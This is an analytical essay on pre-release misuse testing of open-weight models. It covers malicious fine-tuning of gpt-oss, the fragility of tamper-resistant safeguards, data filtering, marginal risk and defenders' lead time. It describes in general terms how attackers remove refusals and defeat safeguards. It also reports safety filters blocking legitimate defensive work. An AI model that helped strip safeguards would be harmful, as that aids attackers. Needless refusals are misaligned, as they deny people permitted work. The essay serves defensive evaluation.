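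## Testing an open-weight model as attackers would modify it

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first modify the model as an attacker would, making it as dangerous as possible, and test that version as well as the one it plans to release. If even the modified version can't help with serious harm, attackers gain much less from having the weights, because evaluators have already tried the modifications attackers would make. This reply to Barnett and Thiergart depends on evaluators being better than attackers at using the weights, since publishing them gives both sides the same access.

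Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained the model further to make it as dangerous as an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those figures apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

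### An attacker with a million dollars

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computation, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is at least as well funded as the European code's example of an organised group, which has up to €1 million for its whole operation. The researchers also used the training software behind OpenAI's own reasoning models, and few attackers have anything as good.

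OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell almost to zero, with little loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained one version further for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag exercises. It did not release either version.

For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

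| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

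The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer. The modified version beat the human experts' baseline of 20 per cent, so a test of the released version alone would have missed this knowledge. But the modified model stayed below the experts on both protocol tests, even after extra training aimed at this weakness. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, in which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

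The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Other attempts to improve the agent added four points at most.

Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. The result is therefore more reassuring about unskilled attackers, who need a model that can manage a long task, than about skilled ones.

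Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much with a formula for the share of exercises that a model solves within *k* tries:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* = *k*^*α*.

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single try, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to fail in the same way again. Tries are fully independent when *α* is 1, but at 0.5, 367 tries are worth only about 19 independent ones. After fitting the curve to the modified model's results, they estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75 per cent of the professional exercises. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but that the number would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

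According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in biology or hacking even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what attackers could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

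### What METR checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. In an account of the review published in October 2025, METR said it had seen an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR therefore reviewed how OpenAI planned to run the test, and read the published results for gpt-oss only later.

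METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. In response to the recommendations, OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version of the published-protocol test, because the earlier version had overstated their performance. It also added training data closer to that test, described the attacker it assumed, and showed how much of the model's improvement came from removing refusals. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight.

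The sixth recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". The criteria matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, all but the published-protocol test. METR wanted to know why that remaining test counted and what score would be too high. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has internal thresholds fixed in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can compare the modified gpt-oss with o3, but they can't check whether OpenAI was right to rate o3 below "High".

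METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or whether its thresholds were sound. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result. An attacker who could never have paid for that training could then download the retrained model.

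The review was also less independent than an outside audit. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

### What the test could not include

Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better. Their agents used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results from scaffolds that divide a task among several agents. Their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Doing so might have revealed more ability.

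An attacker could also make up for what gpt-oss lacks by adding another model. gpt-oss reads only text, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* treats this as a limit on its use in laboratory work that requires vision. An attacker could pair it with a model that reads images, much as Brown and colleagues combined a strong model with a weak one.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. OpenAI described the skills and budget of the attacker it assumed fairly well, but not how long the attacker would keep trying. This omission is serious for an open-weight model because attackers can keep the model indefinitely.

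Evaluators can allow for later improvements by requiring the modified model to fail by a wide margin. gpt-oss did so on the simulated networks, where it completed none of the five without hints, even though OpenAI rated four of them easy. Its margin in biology was much smaller. It already matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and o3 scored below the experts on only one of OpenAI's four original tests.

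### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers would have less to forecast if attackers could not remove the safeguards built into a model's weights. Several research groups have tried to build such safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of their methods and found both much weaker than their inventors had reported.

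One method, RepNoise, tries to replace the model's internal representation of harmful material with random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other, TAR, first makes the model unlearn knowledge about weapons, then trains it to resist attempts to restore it. TAR's inventors tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights.

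Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples. They ran each attack five times. In two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected original. The inventors' result fell within the range of the five runs, so it was a correct measurement, but of only one possible outcome. An attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues varied the random element in the attack, and its results changed with other small details, such as the format of the test questions.

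The methods may still force attackers to spend more effort. Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. One standard rating for safes means only that the safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which kinds of modification its safeguard resists, and for how long.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology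 text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. This was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

A model can use dangerous knowledge that it never learned if somebody supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. An additional safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also used small models, which they trained only until the unfiltered version could answer half the questions on a four-choice biology test, where guessing would get a quarter right. Filtering may work differently in a model that can deduce the information that the filter removed.

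OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that success may depend on the details of the filter. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

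Even the 10,000 steps may be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the attacker also has to find suitable training data, and nobody knows how hard that is. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who doesn't know what the model is missing, but an organised group with a trained biologist could probably restore it. Evaluators who want to rely on a filter have to test the model with the missing documents supplied, as well as after fine-tuning.

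### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI also defended publishing gpt-oss on the grounds of marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what already exists. Even a dangerous model adds little if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one. The argument is strong for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw the ones already in circulation, so withholding an equivalent model protects hardly anyone.

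The evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. An underestimate would make the danger added by gpt-oss look larger than it was, which biases the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion.

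The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret, because two models with the same score can pose different risks. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. But OpenAI can ban that attacker or withdraw o3, and it can't do either with gpt-oss.

A larger problem arises when developers use the argument one after another. Suppose a model can cause a catastrophe once it scores 100 on some test, and the best open model scores 60. Every developer promises to release nothing that scores more than 5 points above the best open model at the time. The eighth release can reach 100, even though every developer kept its promise and could truthfully say it had added little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

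The baseline rose while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and their scores confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Casper and colleagues reviewed developers' technical reports and found no mention of tests on modified versions in those for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. If a model is judged only by the danger it adds beyond existing models, developers that publish little about their testing can raise the baseline of danger for more careful developers.

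Hacking scores from 2026 show a similar step. A joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking in June and scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, scored 32 per cent, 8 points higher. The developer of the next open model can use K3's score as the new baseline.

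Developers could instead measure every release against the models available on a fixed date, which would show how small additions accumulate. But Zhang notes that it is often hard to agree on what attackers could have done without the model. An absolute limit is simpler, but it works only if nearly every capable developer observes it. In the example, a company that stops at 95 prevents nothing if a competitor releases a model at 100.

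### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, counted 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land reported 77 within three days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, listed more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend but Anthropic did not.

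The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a large community can look for flaws in open models and develop safeguards. Many signatories sell chips, computing services or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in keeping models open. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has the opposite interest.

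Outside testers can check claims about a safeguard when its inventors publish the protected model. Qi and colleagues did this for two safeguards and showed that both were weaker than advertised. Testers of a closed model depend on the access its developer allows, and the developer may change the model between tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists fixed versions, repeatable attacks and community review among the advantages of evaluating open weights.

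Outside testers also add search time. In the earlier example of 20 routes to harm, evaluators with 3,000 hours miss one route on average. If independent testers search for another 3,000 hours, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given route the first team missed. But if they can start only when the weights are public, attackers start at the same time. The testers can then warn the people at risk, but the developer can't recall the model.

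Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gives a limited group access first and publishes the weights later. This would let outsiders do some of the searching while the developer could still decide not to publish. They found no mention of staged release in the technical reports they reviewed, including those for ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025.

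Hugging Face gave the signatories a practical example when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Its staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack using advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, according to CBS News. The staff turned to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which were useful for this work because they comply with such requests, the same trait that makes them useful to attackers.

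A developer could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted closed model, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. But a company already under attack may not have time to apply, and many small organisations would never pass the vetting.

It is much less certain whether openness favours defenders in general. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is also an unusually capable victim, with engineers who run open models every day.

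Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post. He opposes a ban on open weights and agrees that they widen access and increase competition, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case.

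Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he wants those tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous. The tests could settle this only if evaluators test open models as attackers could modify them. Testing only the released version would unfairly favour open models, because it would count refusals as a safeguard even though anyone can remove them. Amodei also says the testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part.

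The signatories' argument is mainly about benefits, which could justify publishing a model even if evaluators had probably missed something, so it doesn't show that the evaluators caught everything. AISI, which has tested open models repeatedly, warns that the models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports.

### What developers have published about recent open models

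Casper and colleagues know of no leading open-weight model other than OpenAI's gpt-oss whose developer reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. Reports on six of the ten language model families they reviewed mentioned removing unsafe training data, but only gpt-oss came with tests of a modified version. They caution that developers may have done work without reporting it.

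Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions about it from the news site TechCrunch, according to The Next Web. The public results come from SaferAI. It judged GLM-5.2 to be no more than a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

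Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July, so the public had evidence about the model's hacking skills a few days before the weights were due. K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 Chrome tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

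TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights and a technical report. The government assessment doesn't describe what misuse tests Moonshot ran itself.

Those government results are a lower bound on what attackers can now do with K3. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they report no results for a fine-tuned version. Since K3 was already willing to attack, removing its refusals would probably add little to its hacking scores. Specialised training might add more, although it hardly improved gpt-oss. Attackers can also make more attempts. A model that completes the simulated network once in ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once in another ten, if the attempts are independent. To find out before publication how much further training would add, the institutes would have needed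 Moonshot to give them the weights or let them fine-tune the model on its servers.

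## How long a head start lasts and whether it is long enough

Suppose evaluators discover in January that a new closed model can break into a common office router. The developer keeps the model off the market and warns the router's manufacturer, which writes a fix. In May another company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, and criminals download it. Most owners don't install the fix until October. The evaluators have a four-month head start, but most of the routers stay open to attack for five months after it ends.

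Finding a dangerous use first gives full protection only if the lead time, *L*, is longer than the response time, *R*:

*L* > *R*.

Lead time and response time both start when evaluators discover the dangerous use. Lead time ends when attackers can carry it out. Response time ends when defenders have made it harmless, so it includes any weeks the developer spends deciding whom to warn. If attackers find the use before evaluators do, *L* is negative, and even an instant response may come too late.

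### Estimating lead time from open models

As long as a closed model's security and safeguards hold, attackers have to wait for an equally capable model they can run themselves. The lag between closed models and equally capable open-weight ones is therefore a rough estimate of evaluators' lead time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used this index and found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the gap at three months.

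A lag of this kind is usually measured backwards from an open model's release date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does a similar calculation with a different index, counting back to the date a closed model first scored as high. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the calculation doesn't predict when an open model will reach that.

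The wait could be longer than the lag suggests. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart according to Epoch AI's table.

AISI compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, with that of older closed models. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It therefore lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, also matched older closed systems.

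The gap may no longer be shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch used its own index, so the two estimates don't establish a trend.

### Why danger may arrive sooner or later than the scores suggest

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, which makes the models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average, the real lag would be nearly eight months. However, private tests can exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly.

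The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Claude Mythos Preview first completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in April 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it three months later, in July. But if the two rounds of tests were comparable, K3's average progress barely exceeded that of April's second-best model and fell well short of Mythos Preview's. Defenders facing many attackers should plan for the shorter lag, because one successful attack may be enough.

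An open model may also become dangerous before it matches the closed model that alarmed the evaluators. If the dangerous use needs less ability than the closed model has, an older open model with a better scaffold may already be capable of it.

Some attackers need more than the model. A hacker can start the day they get it, but someone who wants to make a virus still has to do the laboratory work.

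The measured lags start at the closed model's release, so evaluators who test it before release gain some extra time. They may have no lead if they don't discover a dangerous use until a year after release, since open models may have caught up by then.

Theft can eliminate the lead time, and the leading developers' security probably wouldn't stop a determined state. Distillation can also shorten the lead. In September 2026, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*, three American agencies warned that AI companies based in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Evaluators can therefore plan on four to seven months only for attackers who depend on published models, since a state may have a much shorter wait.

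### How long defenders need

Software can be quick to repair. The Linux kernel's maintainers merge some fixes in a few days, but the people who run the software then have to install them. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited about two months later. WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not updated them or could not.

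Response time differs between owners, so a lead that is too short to protect every owner can still protect many. Suppose a manufacturer takes a month to write a fix, and half of the remaining owners install it in each later month. With a four-month lead, one owner in eight is still vulnerable when attackers are ready. With a seven-month lead, one in 64 is.

Publishing a fix can also shorten the lead time, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. AI makes this work faster. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

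Biological threats take much longer to prepare for. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine tested in a large trial in December, about eleven months later. Producing enough doses and vaccinating people took longer still.

Suppose evaluators find that a closed model could help a trained biologist make such a virus, and open models catch up in seven months. If a vaccine takes eleven months, defenders are at least four months late, unless the biologist needs that long in the laboratory. Defenders can respond faster with measures that don't depend on the particular virus, such as stocks of masks. But if evaluators publicly name the virus they are worried about, they may help attackers choose it. Warnings are less useful against viruses than against software attacks, so keeping the model away from attackers matters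 more.

Encryption is slow to replace because the same methods are built into browsers, servers, payment systems and devices that may stay in use for decades. Governments were already planning to replace some of these methods because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics. In 2022, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave operators of national security systems until 2035 to finish the change, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022).

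That early start helped when AI companies found weaknesses of a different kind in 2026, because NIST had chosen its first four post-quantum methods in 2022. Without them, defenders would have had to develop and test new mathematics before they could replace anything.

### The encryption disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency said these discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a significant threat to sensitive information. It urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

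The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies signed a second statement saying the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

A threat can be urgent without being immediate if defenders need a long time to respond. For example, a threat five years away is already urgent for an organisation that needs nine years to replace its encryption. Attackers can also record encrypted data now to decrypt later, and the NSA said they were already doing this.

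That evening, eight technology companies backed the government's advice. Arab News quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the eight, as saying that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". The British government, however, said there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used encryption.

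The companies have not disclosed which systems are affected, how the attacks work, how much computation the attacks need or exactly when researchers found them. It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third developer might soon find them too.

The companies don't call this work a misuse evaluation in their statement, although their description comes close. They say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time by making discoveries early. They don't say whether the researchers were imitating attackers or simply giving the models difficult mathematics. The case is therefore good evidence that testing before release can produce a head start, but weak evidence that misuse evaluations find what attackers would find.

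### Anthropic's separate findings

Anthropic had published other cryptographic research two days before the NSA's warning, and many people confused the two. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, and the companies later confirmed this.

The published papers concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new post-quantum standards. An unreleased Claude model helped find a quantum algorithm that would solve some lattice problems faster than known methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is far slower than existing attacks. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports Anthropic's conclusion that the result does not affect current security in practice, though it lowers the company's long-term confidence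 in one family of lattices.

Anthropic had first shared drafts with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The cryptographers recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods and designing systems so that one method can quickly replace another, which would speed up the response to any later discovery. They also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each had taken. With those details, outsiders could judge how much evidence a failed attack provides of a system's strength.

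Keeping the drafts private let rumours spread for days, and one critic quoted by thezvi blamed the secrecy for unnecessary panic. A third finding added to the confusion. Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* recounts that in July Anthropic had announced an attack on a simplified version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a common way of encrypting data.

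### One fast response and several slow ones

On 3 December, Google announced one of the first concrete responses in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve encryption. These authorities issue the certificates that let a browser check that it has reached the real website. Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone visiting a site that still depends on a P-256 authority.

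Neither the NSA nor the two AI companies have confirmed that P-256 is one of the affected systems. UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning* reports that several cryptographers inferred it from the NSA's advice. Mozilla, which is also phasing out P-256 certificates, said it had no inside information. Because outsiders could make such inferences even though the warning named no system, warning defenders can also help attackers decide where to look.

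Google can act quickly because websites already replace their certificates regularly. About one in four unexpired certificates depends on a P-256 authority, but nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). Most site owners won't have to do anything, because their hosting provider or certificate authority will handle the change at the next renewal.

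The change is also partial, because Chrome will check the authorities' keys but not the website's own key. UNN cites an estimate that slightly more than half of the certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key. Google's target for its own full transition is 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026).

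Governments have set later dates. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. The European Union aims to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

To compare these dates with the lead time, suppose that attackers could exploit the weaknesses as soon as they had an open model as capable as those that found them, and that they would get one four to seven months after 2 December 2026. They would then be ready between early April and early July 2027.

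| Response | Latest completion date | Months after 2 December 2026 | In time with a 4-month lead? | In time with a 7-month lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome rejects P-256 authorities | 15 March 2027 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic replace their own encryption | 30 June 2027 | 6.9 | No | Barely |
| Google completes its transition | End of 2029 | 37 | No | No |
| EU protects high-risk systems | End of 2030 | 49 | No | No |
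| American agencies finish | End of 2035 | 109 | No | No |

Even with the longer lead, an American agency that finished at the end of 2035 would be exposed for about eight and a half years. The first two responses are fast because a single company controls each, whereas a government has to coordinate many organisations and suppliers.

The lead could be shorter than in this comparison, because the companies made their discoveries before 2 December. If they made them three months before that date, a four-month lead would end in early January, before Chrome's deadline. An attacker who stole the method would not need to wait for a model. The lead could also be much longer, because the companies used unreleased models, which may be further ahead than the released models used to measure the lags. A practical attack may also need more computation than most attackers can get.

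Data that has to stay secret needs a longer lead. If an organisation keeps using the old encryption until time *R*, and its data must stay secret for a further period *S*, it needs

*L* > *R* + *S*.

Suppose a hospital can replace its encryption in three months, but its patients' records must stay private for 20 years. Someone who copied the encrypted records on the last day of the old system could read them once an attack on that encryption became possible, so the hospital needs a lead time of more than 20 years. Signatures on website certificates need less lead time, because an attacker has to forge one while browsers still accept it.

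### Giving defenders the model first

A developer can use the lead time to give defenders a dangerous model before attackers can get anything similar. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and kept it off general sale. That head start depended on keeping other people out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but limited access to its most powerful hacking abilities, so the head start also depends on safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using those abilities.

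Early access to a model can help far more people than the few who receive it. If the maker of a popular browser uses the model to find and fix 100 flaws, everyone who installs the update benefits. A developer with a few months' lead can protect the most people by giving access first to the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software.

The main objection is that most defenders don't get the model. A browser update won't fix a hospital's badly configured network or stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. The hospital has to find and fix those weaknesses itself, and it may not have the model or the staff.

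The selected organisations may also be the ones that need the least help. Large technology companies already employ security researchers, while a small company may have none. Even Hugging Face, which has skilled engineers, had to use open-weight models during the July attack.

Giving everyone the model would remove the head start, but a developer can widen access in stages. Each organisation added increases the risk of a breach. If each had a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one breach would be about 40 per cent with 50 organisations and over 99 per cent with 500. Such a breach is easier to end than a theft of the weights.

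Restricting one model also can't stop competitors from releasing others. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and both appeared in April 2026. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.5 as available to customers from 23 April. OpenAI could still monitor its customers, but the defenders Anthropic chose to receive Mythos Preview had only weeks before outsiders could use another very capable model.

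The American government might not review the open models that would end a head start. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

A developer therefore has to decide when to widen access before it knows exactly how long its lead will last. Suppose a hospital needs three months with the model to find and fix the weaknesses in its own systems. If open models will catch up in seven months, the hospital needs access by the end of the fourth month. If they will catch up in four months, it needs access by the end of the first, when the makers of widely used software may still be fixing the flaws they have found.
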